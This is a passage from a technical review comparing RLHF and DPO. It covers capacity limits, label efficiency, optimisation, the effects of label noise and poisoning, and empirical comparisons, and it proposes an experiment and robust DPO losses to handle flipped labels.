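Shi and colleagues also examine cases where the networks can't represent the true reward or the best policy, while still assuming unlimited labels and exact optimisation. For example, suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long answer, with true rewards of 0, 3 and 1. The reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, beta is 0.1, and annotators compare all three pairs equally often.

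Suppose also that a limited reward model can only add the same amount of reward for each step up in length, and a limited policy can only multiply the odds by the same factor for each step. The table shows the average true reward of the trained policies and what Shi and colleagues prove about each case in general. The reference policy's average true reward is 1.33.

| Too limited | RLHF | DPO | General result |
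|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.00 | 3.00 | The methods tie |
| Policy only | 1.43 | 1.05 | RLHF is at least as good |
| Reward model only | 1.05 | 3.00 | DPO is at least as good |
| Both, in the same way | 1.05 | 1.05 | The methods tie |

If the two models are limited in different ways, either method can perform better. Shi and colleagues compare policies by average reward minus the KL penalty, but subtracting the penalty wouldn't change the ranking here.

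With a limited policy, DPO has to fit all three comparisons with one number. The long and medium answers' wins over the short one together outweigh the long answer's loss to the medium one. The best fit adds 0.37 to the implicit reward for each step up in length, so the policy gives the long answer 97% of the time, which is worse than not training at all. RLHF's reward model correctly scores the medium answer highest, so reinforcement learning settles on the best mixture the policy can produce, which is 52% long answers, 30% medium and 18% short. DPO selects the policy that best predicts the labels, and when the policy is limited, that may not be the one that earns the most reward.

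If only the reward model is limited, it makes the same mistake about length, and the RLHF policy learns that mistake. DPO doesn't use a reward model, so it finds the medium-length answer.

New human labels can correct some of these errors. In online DPO, annotators compare responses from the current policy during training. A policy that mostly gave long answers would soon receive labels showing that medium ones were better, and in the example its average reward would rise from 1.05 to 1.43. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO can beat both standard methods when the reward model and policy are limited in the same way. They also construct a case where only the policy is limited and online DPO still falls short of RLHF.

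It is hard to say which case is most realistic. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters and its reward model had 6 billion, which suggests that the reward model was more limited. But Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has the harder job, because it must choose each word according to how the rest of the response is likely to turn out, while a reward model scores a finished response.

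The experiments on these cases used GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, with an existing reward model as the true reward. RLHF did better than online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers were frozen. Online DPO did better when only the last block and output layer of the reward model were trained. It also did better when both models were restricted, probably because the restrictions hurt the reward model more.

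### How many labels each method needs

Even if both methods would eventually reach the same policy, one may need far more labels to get there. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analysed how far each method falls short of the highest possible true reward with n labels. Leaving out constants and the cost of staying near the reference policy, they found shortfalls of

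$$\text{RLHF}:\ \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO}:\ \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

where d_R is the number of adjustable parameters in the reward model and d_P is the number in the policy. If both have 10,000 parameters and beta is 0.1, the formulas give the same shortfall at one million labels. They favour RLHF with fewer labels and DPO with more.

That comparison is misleading if the two models use the same features. Nika and colleagues assume that rewards, and the logarithms of the policy's unnormalised probabilities, are weighted sums of features. When those features are identical, both methods solve the same logistic regression, so they reach the same policy from any dataset, apart from the effect of limits the proofs place on the size of the weights. Shi and colleagues also note that the methods need the same number of labels in this setting. The different formulas must therefore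 come from the analysis, not the methods.

The roles of d_R and d_P are more informative because they suggest that RLHF needs fewer labels when the reward takes fewer parameters to describe than the policy does. Nika and colleagues also find that if the reward model can't represent the true reward, RLHF has an extra error that more labels won't remove. DPO can shrink this error by lowering beta as the dataset grows, provided its policy class contains the best policy. This agrees with the third row of the table above. In practice, developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network, so counting parameters rarely favours either method.

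Shi and colleagues show that RLHF can need fewer labels than DPO even when the reward model and the policy have the same number of parameters. In their example, a response consists of two tokens, and only k of the d features of the first token affect the reward. A reward model scores the finished response, so it only has to find those k features. A policy has to choose the first token before it knows the second, so it must learn how well the reference policy tends to follow up each possible first token, which can depend on all d features.

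Shi and colleagues measure the average squared error in the estimated reward gaps. Ignoring constants, it is

$$\text{reward model}:\ \frac{k\log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO}:\ \frac{d}{n}$$

When d is 10,000 and k is 10, k log d is about 92, so DPO needs roughly 109 times as many labels as RLHF to reach the same error.

This advantage depends on narrow conditions in which the models are linear, the second token's effect on the reward is known in advance, and the fitting procedure exploits the fact that few features matter. The proof doesn't directly extend to responses of three or more tokens. Reaching the faster rate also requires searching over sets of features, which is generally impractical with 10,000 features.

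For a practical fitting method, the guaranteed error is only √(k log d/n). The proof that DPO can't beat an error of d/n applies when n is at least about d², which here means 100 million labels. With that many labels, the practical method's guaranteed error is about 0.001, while DPO's error is about 0.0001. The practical method may do better than its guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that it beats DPO. More direct support comes from GPT-2 experiments with 1,000 to 9,000 labels, in which ordinary reward models outperformed DPO's implicit rewards as the number of labels fell.

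### Why a reward model might still help

A reward model can't add information about what people prefer. Its scores for new responses are predictions based on the preference labels and the model it started from, not new human judgements. This is an instance of the data processing inequality, a result in information theory which states that processing data can't increase the information it contains about its source. DPO can use the same labels and start from the same model, so it is surprising that RLHF often does better.

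Swamy and colleagues looked for an explanation by training Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. They trained reward models and DPO policies on the same labels, starting from the same fine-tuned model. For the two-stage method, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers used the best and worst as a new preference pair. They then trained on these pairs with DPO instead of PPO, so both methods used the same optimiser. GPT-4o judged the results, and the two-stage method won clearly. It also improved a policy already trained with DPO, without new human labels.

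They then tested several possible explanations for the gap.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The two-stage method trains for longer | Gave both methods the same number of updates | The gap remained |
| It stays closer to the reference policy | Used the same form of regularisation for both | The gap remained |
| Extra generated data make optimisation easier | Nearly tripled the generated data by adding prompts | Win rate barely changed |
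| Reward models make better use of varied data | Trained everything on summaries from one model | The second stage still improved the DPO policy |

Swamy and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't completely rule out any of the explanations. DPO may also do worse because reward models generalise better to unfamiliar responses, but this can't be its only disadvantage, since reward models were also better at predicting held-out labels from the original dataset.

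Swamy and colleagues propose that judging a summary is easier to learn than writing one. If networks tend to need fewer labels to learn simple functions, RLHF can learn a good, simple reward from relatively few labels. Its second stage then only has to search policies that are best for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies. In support of this idea, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy.

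If they are right, the gap should disappear on tasks where writing is as easy to learn as judging. They tested two such tasks. In the first, the policy wrote two-word summaries, and the second stage improved win rate by at most about one point. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. A reward model can predict this score well only if it has learned the reference summary, and a policy that had learned it could copy it. The second stage brought no improvement on this task.

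Both tasks used automatic labels instead of human ones. This probably doesn't explain the results, because GPT-4o also supplied the labels in the test with summaries from one model, and the second stage still helped there. Two-word summaries may leave less room for improvement, but the ROUGE-L result is harder to explain that way, since another round of DPO raised the score slightly.

When Swamy and colleagues reduced the number of labels for the original summarisation task, the gap stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points. They expect it to vanish with unlimited labels, because enough data would identify the best policy directly. If so, DPO needs more data on this task but can eventually reach the same quality.

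### When training misses the optimum

Equivalence also requires exact optimisation, which is unrealistic for both methods. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, show that RLHF's objective is a form of win rate, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The objective converts each preference probability to log-odds before averaging, a conversion that works only if the Bradley-Terry model holds. Any improvement in the objective therefore means a better win rate on this scale or a smaller penalty.

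DPO has the same best policy but no such guarantee before training reaches it. Its loss can fall while the policy becomes more likely to produce bad responses that are not in the data. Zhang and Ranganath show that the loss can fall without win rate improving, even if annotators label new responses from the policy throughout training. If two policies are both short of the optimum, the one with the lower DPO loss can therefore be worse.

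RLHF has the better objective but is harder to optimise. In experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, Zhang and Ranganath used an automatic judge to label the preference pairs and measure win rates. On the OpenAssistant dataset, RLHF with a learned reward model had win rates of 58% to 67% against the original model, depending on beta, well below what the theory predicted for exact optimisation.

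Zhang and Ranganath removed all error from the reward by replacing the learned reward model with the judge itself, but win rates fell to between 44% and 54%. This may be because the judge compared each response with a single random response from the original model, which made its scores more variable. Across all the versions of the method they tried, final training loss predicted win rate better than beta or the choice of judge did. A more accurate reward therefore helps little if reinforcement learning can't make good use of it. They conclude that RLHF is better than DPO in theory but harder to optimise.

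### Whether noise widens the gap

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) studies RLHF and DPO when labels are flipped at random at a known rate e to protect annotators' privacy, which is mathematically the same as random error. With linear rewards and a training loss that corrects for the flips, the error from limited data grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e) for both methods, as in Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' bound for DPO. Neither method therefore copes better with random flips.

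Their two bounds differ mainly because they require the labelled pairs to cover different responses. RLHF's bound requires good coverage only of the policy that RLHF is compared with, such as the best one, while DPO's requires good coverage of every policy DPO could have chosen. Zhou and colleagues cite a proof that standard DPO can't avoid this requirement. But their version of RLHF is unusually cautious, because it scores each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the labels. Ordinary RLHF doesn't do this, so it may not have the same advantage.

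Randomly flipped labels increase the error bounds of DPO and RLHF by the same factor, which widens any gap between them caused by coverage. Suppose poor coverage gives DPO a bound of 4 and RLHF a bound of 1. With 20% of labels flipped, the bounds become 6.7 and 1.7. The difference grows from 3 to 5, but DPO's bound is still four times RLHF's. These are upper limits on error, so the gap between the actual errors could behave differently.

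The summarisation results suggest that noise might hardly widen the gap in win rate. Randomly flipping labels has roughly the same effect as shrinking the dataset, and Swamy and colleagues found that the gap stayed similar as they reduced the number of labels. They didn't add noise to test this directly.

Zhou and colleagues also consider an adversary who inspects the data and then changes a share α of the labels. This adds to both bounds an error that doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. The error is proportional to √α, or to α if the data cover all the features well. If the random flips happen before the adversary acts, the added error also grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2e), because the correction for flips gives every label more weight, including those the adversary changed.

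The methods may still react differently to misleading labels in practice. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) finds that when deliberately misleading data favour a policy far from the reference policy, DPO tends to stay closer to the reference policy than RLHF does. If reward models learn simple functions from fewer labels, which helps RLHF when labels are merely noisy, they should also quickly learn a simple shared bias, such as a preference for length. RLHF could then pick up the bias sooner than DPO.

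## What direct comparisons of RLHF and DPO show

When researchers have trained models with RLHF and DPO on the same human labels and tuned PPO carefully, RLHF has usually performed slightly better. Hardly any of them varied how noisy the labels were, so their results are weak evidence about whether noise limits both methods to the same level of performance.

### Comparisons on human labels

Rafailov and colleagues reported the first comparisons in 2023, which favoured DPO. In the main one, both methods started from the same 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model, fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts. Humans had labelled the preference pairs, but a different model had generated the summaries in them. GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries above the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. The researchers had hardly tuned DPO's beta, so DPO might have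 done better with more tuning.

Their other two comparisons were weaker tests of RLHF. On HH-RLHF dialogues, they could not get a public PPO-trained model to beat Pythia 2.8B, a base model with no preference training, so they compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead. DPO did as well or better. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the labels, DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. With those scores PPO had a perfect reward, so it must have done worse because of the reinforcement learning itself rather than noise.

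*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion on HH-RLHF, using the researchers' improved implementation of PPO. They trained Llama 2 7B on the dataset's human labels with both methods and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses. PPO won 42% of comparisons, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties. A separate reward model, not used in training with either method, gave PPO's responses an average score of 0.718 and DPO's 0.611.

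The researchers made three changes to PPO. They normalised its estimates of how much better each response was than expected, used larger batches, and let the reference policy slowly follow the trained one. These changes raised PPO's score on HH-RLHF only from 0.706 to 0.718, but on programming problems they determined whether PPO helped or hurt. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 38.6% of introductory problems within five attempts. Basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%, while PPO with all three changes raised it to 44.4%. Automatic tests supplied the reward, so label noise did not affect these programming results. The moving reference policy also complicates the comparison with DPO, because it lets PPO move further from the starting model than a fixed one would.

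The same researchers found a case where DPO only appeared to have reached a limit. They trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, and measured how often the model's responses were safe.

| Training | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| PPO | 99.5% |
| DPO | 55.4% |
| DPO, after fine-tuning the starting model on safe responses | 71.8% |
| The same, without pairs in which both responses were unsafe | 80.8% |
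| The same, also without pairs in which both were safe | 95.8% |
| DPO repeated four times on new responses labelled by a reward model | 99.9% |

Fine-tuning the starting model added 16 points with no change to the preference labels, so much of DPO's deficit came from a mismatch between the responses in the dataset and those the model tended to write. The task called for helpfulness as well as safety, and PPO's responses scored well above the repeated DPO policy's on helpfulness (1.69 against −2.96, where 0 is the score of a publicly released model).

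In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on five datasets. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, and capped each dataset at 60,908 pairs. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs as DPO, although PPO also generated new responses during training. The scores below are averages over six categories of ability, measured with 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

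| Dataset | Source of labels | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | Users of the site | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| StackExchange | Votes on a website | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Nectar | Language model | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outscored DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. The choice of dataset mattered much more, changing DPO's score by 6.3 points. Some differences between the methods also cancel out in the averages. On HH-RLHF, DPO scored 2.0 points higher on truthfulness and PPO scored 1.7 points higher on coding. On Chatbot Arena, both methods left the model worse overall than before training. Its safety score fell from 91.8 to 79.4 with PPO and to 67.3 with DPO. Without the safety score, DPO would have led on that dataset by almost a point.

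In these comparisons, which used human labels and models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, well-tuned PPO did as well as DPO or somewhat better. The results don't show how either method would have done with cleaner labels, because the researchers had no cleaner version of the same human datasets.

### Comparisons from 2026

Two more recent papers are often relevant to arguments about whether the choice of method matters, but neither tests RLHF on human preferences. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with seven other methods that train the policy directly on preference pairs. It does not test RLHF, but it cites earlier comparisons with RLHF that exposed limits of direct methods, including one by Tang and colleagues (2024).

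Each method was tuned over at least six values of beta and four learning rates. GPT-4o then compared a 3-billion-parameter model's summaries of 500 Reddit posts with reference summaries. Seven of the eight methods won between 90.2% and 92.6% of the time. The margin of error is about 2.5 points either way, so this test could not reliably rank those seven.

The methods did differ on ArenaHard, a harder benchmark. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels come from a language model, the four methods that compare the two responses in a pair won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons, while the four that raise or lower each response's probability separately won 13.5% to 17.3%. The "blur" in the title therefore applies to only some differences between losses.

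*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports about 240 training runs with Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes. It compares DPO with SGRPO, a version of GRPO that generates new solutions during training. The main test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems whose answers a program can check. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at the training problems, without human labels. The paper describes no reward model learned from preferences, so this was not two-stage RLHF.

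| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
| SGRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | Not run | Not run |

At 1.5 billion parameters, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points, far more than the variation between random seeds, but at 0.5 billion it scored slightly lower than DPO. Li didn't run SGRPO at the two larger sizes, and its results there would be hard to predict from the smaller models. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference policy, was 10 points worse than DPO at 1.5 billion and 2 points better at 7 billion. The odd scores at 3 billion are mostly due to formatting. The starting model got 62.9% of answers right when the marking program accepted any format.

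Li also trained 20 direct methods, including DPO itself, five times each at 1.5 billion parameters. None was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons, and Li concludes that changing the loss function adds only about one point. The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The best variant averaged 4.1 points more than DPO and still wasn't significantly better, so the experiment could easily have missed smaller real improvements. Li puts the chance of detecting a one-point difference at 80%, which can't be right if a four-point difference wasn't significant. Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses for all five seeds, yet lists varying accuracy for every method and doesn't explain the inconsistency.

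SGRPO's lead is good evidence that learning from new, checkable solutions can help a small model on the task it trains on. The experiment involved no human disagreement, so the result isn't evidence about how such disagreement affects training.

### The claim that both methods stop at human disagreement

Ball (2025), in *CAPE*, makes the strongest claim about a limit shared by RLHF and DPO. CAPE is a training method from Ball's company, Superficial Labs, that turns requirements into rules a program or another model can check, corrects outputs that break them, and fine-tunes the model on the corrected outputs. Ball argues that RLHF and DPO both "plateau at human disagreement", which he puts at 30 to 50%, and says his experiments confirm that they plateau similarly. He bases that range on the Anthropic paper from 2022, which does not support it.

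The experiments used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and three tasks: calling a calculator with the right numbers, writing code without unsafe operations, and citing sources. The table shows the average share of outputs that broke a rule.

| Method | Training signal | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | 35.1% |
| DPO | Majority vote of five annotators | 13.1% |
| PPO | Ground truth, scored as right or wrong | 11.6% |
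| PPO | A verdict on each rule | 6.2% |
| DPO | Pairs built from rule verdicts | 5.8% |
| CAPE, open-weight checker | Corrected outputs | 5.6% |
| CAPE, proprietary checker | Corrected outputs | 2.5% |

Neither version of PPO used a reward model trained on human preferences, so Ball didn't test RLHF in the usual sense. The PPO baseline that ended close to DPO learned from ground-truth rewards, so human disagreement could not have limited it. This is evidence against Ball's explanation for the plateau, because removing the human labels barely reduced the violations. The difference between 13.1% and 11.6% is also within the variation between training runs.

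More likely, both signals were only loosely related to the test. A reward for the right outcome doesn't identify which rule the model broke. When Ball gave PPO a verdict on each rule, violations fell to 6.2%, and DPO with pairs built from the same kind of verdicts reached 5.8%. PPO and DPO therefore had similar violation rates in both comparisons, but the rates differed greatly between comparisons, depending on what the signal measured. At least one method in each comparison did not learn from human preferences.

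The 5.8% result shows that DPO can get below 13.1%. It is consistent with the annotators' labels having held DPO back, but it doesn't show that their disagreement was the reason, because rule verdicts are less noisy than votes and also measure exactly what the test measures. Ball could have separated the two effects by flipping some of the rule verdicts at random and training DPO on the result.

It is also unclear whether DPO had stopped improving. Ball's learning curve levels off after about 2,000 training steps on the same labels, but this doesn't show whether more labels would have helped. DPO's violation rate fell from 17.8% with 10% of the data to 15.2% with a quarter, 13.6% with half and 13.1% with all of it. The last improvement is smaller than the variation between runs, so DPO may have been near a limit or may still have been improving slowly.

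Majority voting weakens the argument further. These tasks usually have a right answer, so much of the disagreement would come from mistakes. If annotators made mistakes independently, all at the same rate on every pair, and two of them agreed on only 63% of pairs, a majority of five would still be right about 90% of the time. Voting would not remove a mistake that most annotators shared, but Ball doesn't report how often or why the annotators in the DPO experiment disagreed.

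Another of Ball's results suggests that the starting model matters too. When he applied DPO to a model already trained with CAPE, violations rose only from 2.5% to 2.9%, and the win rate increased from 56.1% to 63.7%, compared with 52.4% for DPO alone. The limit on DPO in the main experiment was therefore not a fixed property of human preferences.

### Adding noise for both methods

No published experiment appears to vary the amount of noise for RLHF and DPO on the same preference pairs. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues come closest, but they tested only one noise level. They used GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews, and a sentiment classifier that scores positive reviews higher served as the gold reward. They kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which left 10,000 for training, and then flipped 40% of the labels.

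Both methods started from the same fine-tuned model. The researchers trained it with DPO for 1,000 steps. For RLHF, they trained a reward model for 1,000 steps and then ran PPO once through the training set. The table gives the average gold reward, including results with two changes to the loss that are meant to reduce the effect of noise.

| Method | Clean labels | 40% flipped | Flipped, smoothed labels | Flipped, corrected loss |
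|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

(Label smoothing treats every label as only probably right. The corrected loss uses the known flip rate.)

With ordinary training, noise hurt PPO about twice as much as DPO. The scores varied between reviews almost exactly as they would if every review scored either 0 or 1, so about 12% of DPO's reviews and 22% of PPO's were not positive.

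This sizeable difference doesn't establish that DPO copes better with noise. DPO's score was 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 after 600, so stopping at a different point could have put it behind PPO. PPO did better than DPO when the labels were smoothed. The reported variation is between reviews, not between training runs, and the researchers gave no KL divergences to show how far each policy had moved.

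The test also used only one dataset size. At a flip rate of 40%, 10,000 labels carry at most about as much information as 400 clean ones. With more data, PPO might have caught up, or both methods might have returned to 0.99. The results with the corrected loss suggest that the noisy labels still contained most of the information the policy needed, so the labels themselves did not cap the methods at 0.88 and 0.78.

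Other noise experiments concentrate on one family of methods. Zhou and colleagues analysed both RLHF and DPO in theory, but their experiments compared DPO only with a corrected version of itself. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced a reward-learning method that treats wrong labels as rare outliers, and showed how to extend it to DPO. Its main result is that the method makes the learned reward more robust, which does not show whether noise harms ordinary RLHF or ordinary DPO more.

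### Why similar scores don't prove a shared limit

Two methods can tie on clean data and still differ in how much noise they tolerate. In the film-review test, both methods scored 0.99 out of a possible 1 with clean labels, but their scores differed by 10 points when 40% of the labels were flipped. Methods that differ in noise tolerance can also tie on noisy data if the test is easy enough for both. The summarisation results of Gorbatovski and colleagues have this problem, with seven methods scoring just above 90%.

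Benchmarks can also be insensitive to reward quality without being saturated. Ivison and colleagues replaced PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same data. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 61.0% to 73.6%, and best-of-N sampling with the larger model scored 4.2 points higher across the benchmarks, but the PPO policy's average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Two policies with similar averages could therefore have learned from rewards of very different quality.

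More human labels had a similarly small effect on these benchmarks. DPO scored 57.8 with 60,908 HH-RLHF pairs and 58.1 with 158,530. Noise need not explain the small gain, because many of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning and coding, which crowdworkers' preferences between two chat responses would probably not improve much even if every label were right.

Judges' random errors make the difference between two methods look smaller than it is. If a judge picks the wrong response with probability e, a true win rate of w is measured as e + (1 − 2e)w. In the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, people who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's agreed with each other only 65% of the time. If all of that disagreement came from random errors, each person would have been wrong 23% of the time, and DPO's measured win rate of 58% would correspond to a true win rate of about 65%. Even before any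 such correction, the 58% had a margin of error of about 6 points either way, because it was based on 272 responses.

A noisy judge also limits the measured win rate. If the judge reverses 8% of verdicts, even a policy that is better on every prompt can't win more than 92% of comparisons on average. If two methods both level off at 92%, the judge's errors might be the only reason they share that limit.

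More comparisons reduce the random error in a win rate but leave any bias in place. Rafailov and colleagues found that when GPT-4 was asked only which summary was better, it favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. Changing its instructions alone changed which method won. A judge with this bias could rate two policies equally because one writes better summaries and the other writes longer ones.

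The measured gap between PPO and DPO also depends on what their responses are compared with. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses to the dataset's chosen responses 57% of the time and DPO's 55% of the time. When GPT-4 compared the same two policies directly, PPO won 42% to 30%. Many responses from both policies were good enough to beat the dataset's, and each counted as one win no matter how much better it was.

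RLHF and DPO could tie for reasons unrelated to noise, even in a sensitive test with a perfect judge, because most comparisons give both methods the same base model and preference pairs. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show that the policies DPO can reach and how quickly it learns depend on which responses the dataset contains and how good they are. If the responses are mediocre, a reward model trained on the same pairs would also have few good examples to learn from, and even flawless labels would only show which mediocre response was better.

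In Li's results, five methods for training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school problems differed by 19.3 points on that task, but all scored between 26.5% and 27.0% on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. Label noise can't explain the tie on MATH, because one of the five methods was ordinary fine-tuning on correct solutions, which used no preference labels. The most likely reason is that none of the training changed what the base model could do on harder problems.

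### An experiment that could settle the question

To find out whether noise limits RLHF and DPO to the same extent, researchers would have to vary the flip rate and the number of labels together. They could use a large reward model as the gold reward, sample pairs of responses from the reference policy, and draw a label for each pair from the Bradley-Terry model. After flipping a known share of the labels, they would train a policy with each method on the same pairs and measure the gold reward of each policy's responses to new prompts.

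*PLC-DPO* (2026) already uses part of this design to compare direct methods. It swaps the chosen and rejected responses at rates of 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, with the same random seed so that every method receives the same wrong labels. It does not include an RLHF arm or a gold reward, and it does not vary the dataset size.

Well-chosen flip rates would make the results easier to interpret. Random flips at rate e multiply the number of labels needed by about 1/(1 − 2e)², which is 4 at a flip rate of 25% and 16 at 37.5%. If each dataset is four times as large as the one before, some noisy datasets should be about as informative as smaller clean ones. The table shows roughly how many clean labels each dataset would be equivalent to.

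| Labels collected | No flips | 25% flipped | 37.5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 625 |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 160,000 | 160,000 | 40,000 | 10,000 |

If the only effect of random flips is to reduce the effective amount of data, a policy trained on 160,000 labels with 37.5% flipped should be about as good as one trained on 10,000 clean labels. The match would be approximate because flips remove more information from pairs where people strongly prefer one response. If the noisy policies kept improving and approached the clean ones as the dataset grew, noise would impose no lasting limit within the range tested. If they levelled off below the clean ones, the researchers could see whether RLHF and DPO stopped at the same gold reward.

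The column without flips is essential because if RLHF beat DPO by the same amount there as in every other column, the gap would have nothing to do with noise. A gap that grew with the flip rate could still reflect a shortage of data, so the researchers would also need to compare cells with the same number of equivalent clean labels.

Researchers would have to tune beta and training length separately in each cell. Flipped labels shrink reward gaps, so a fixed beta would hold back the policies trained on noisy labels however many labels there were, and that would look like a limit. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows how much training length can matter. It reports win rates for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, measured against DPO trained on clean labels for two passes. One pass on clean labels scored 37.8%, while two passes with labels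 flipped at the middle of three rates scored 41.7%. Stopping one pass early therefore did more harm than flipping labels at that rate. Both methods should get the same number of tuning runs, and researchers should choose the settings on prompts they don't use for the final scores.

Two extra arms would help explain any gap. Running PPO directly on the gold reward would show how much quality reinforcement learning loses even with a perfect reward. Training DPO on new responses ranked by the learned reward model, as Swamy and colleagues did, would keep the reward model but remove PPO. If this version matched RLHF under noise and ordinary DPO did not, RLHF's advantage would come from the reward model and the new responses, not from PPO.

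Random flips are the easiest kind of noise to overcome, so the researchers should repeat the experiment with mistakes concentrated on difficult pairs and with a shared bias towards length. Duan and colleagues use uniform swaps as a stand-in for human labels that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory", but swaps imitate only noisy labels well. The two methods might learn a bias towards length at different speeds. Gold reward would show this difference, whereas accuracy on the biased labels would rise as either method learned the bias.

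This experiment doesn't need a large laboratory. Three flip rates, three dataset sizes, two methods and three random seeds make 54 combinations, or 270 runs if each is tested with five values of beta. Li's roughly 240 runs took about 235 GPU-hours and cost about $705. The proposed runs would cost more on average, because most of Li's did not involve reinforcement learning, which took about six times as long as ordinary fine-tuning at 1.5 billion parameters. A large gold reward model would also add to the cost. Even at ten times Li's budget, the experiment would cost less than many human preference datasets.

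## Changes to data and losses that raise the limit

Developers can respond to noisy labels by changing the training loss, collecting labels differently or replacing some human judgements with judgements from another source. A different loss can correct for errors that follow a known pattern, such as randomly flipped labels, but it can't remove a bias that annotators share.

### Label smoothing and the unbiased correction

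Write L(w, l) for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair with its recorded label, and L(l, w) for the loss with the label reversed. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing, which treats every label as right with probability 1 − e:

$$(1-e)\,L(w,l) + e\,L(l,w)$$

Robust DPO, from Ray Chowdhury and colleagues, subtracts the reversed loss and rescales the result:

$$\frac{(1-e)\,L(w,l) - e\,L(l,w)}{1-2e}$$

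They prove that, averaged over random flips at rate e, this equals the DPO loss on the clean label.

Suppose 20% of labels for the necklace pair flip, which turns its 60/40 split into 56/44. With many labels, ordinary DPO learns a gap of 0.24 instead of 0.41. Smoothing in the conservative loss shrinks the gap again, to 0.14, because that loss is smallest at a split of 0.6 × 0.56 + 0.2, or 53.6/46.4. The robust loss is smallest at (0.56 − 0.2)/0.6, which recovers the 60/40 split and the gap of 0.41.

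Label smoothing is more useful when a pair has only one label. Ordinary DPO can always lower its loss by widening the implicit reward gap between the two responses, whereas conservative DPO with e = 0.2 has its lowest loss at a gap of 1.39, which is ln(0.8/0.2). This finite target discourages the network from memorising individual labels, much as IPO's does.

Robust DPO has the opposite weakness. On a single label, its loss falls without limit as the gap grows, because the subtracted term keeps growing. The theory avoids this by limiting the size of the policy's parameters. In practice, the method relies on early stopping or on similar pairs with opposing labels to keep the gap from growing too large.

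The robust loss removes a lasting distortion in the size of reward gaps, but it doesn't restore the information lost when labels are flipped, so developers still need more labels.

### Misjudging the flip rate

Both losses need a value for e, which developers rarely know. The table shows what a model trained with each loss would learn from the 56/44 split under different assumed values of e, and how often the best policy would give the long answer with beta at 0.1 and equal starting odds. The true flip rate is 0.2, and with clean labels the best policy would give the long answer 98% of the time.

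| Assumed flip rate | Conservative gap | Long answer | Robust gap | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 92% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 87% | 0.30 | 95% |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 81% | 0.41 | 98% |
| 0.3 | 0.10 | 72% | 0.62 | 99.8% |
| 0.4 | 0.05 | 62% | 1.39 | Over 99.9% |

Neither loss reverses the majority at any of these settings. But overestimating the flip rate makes robust DPO exaggerate preferences, starting with the most lopsided pairs. For example, a pair with a true 95/5 split has a recorded split of 77/23 when 20% of labels are flipped. If developers assume a flip rate of 22%, the inferred gap is 4.0 instead of 2.94, and at 23% or above it is infinite.

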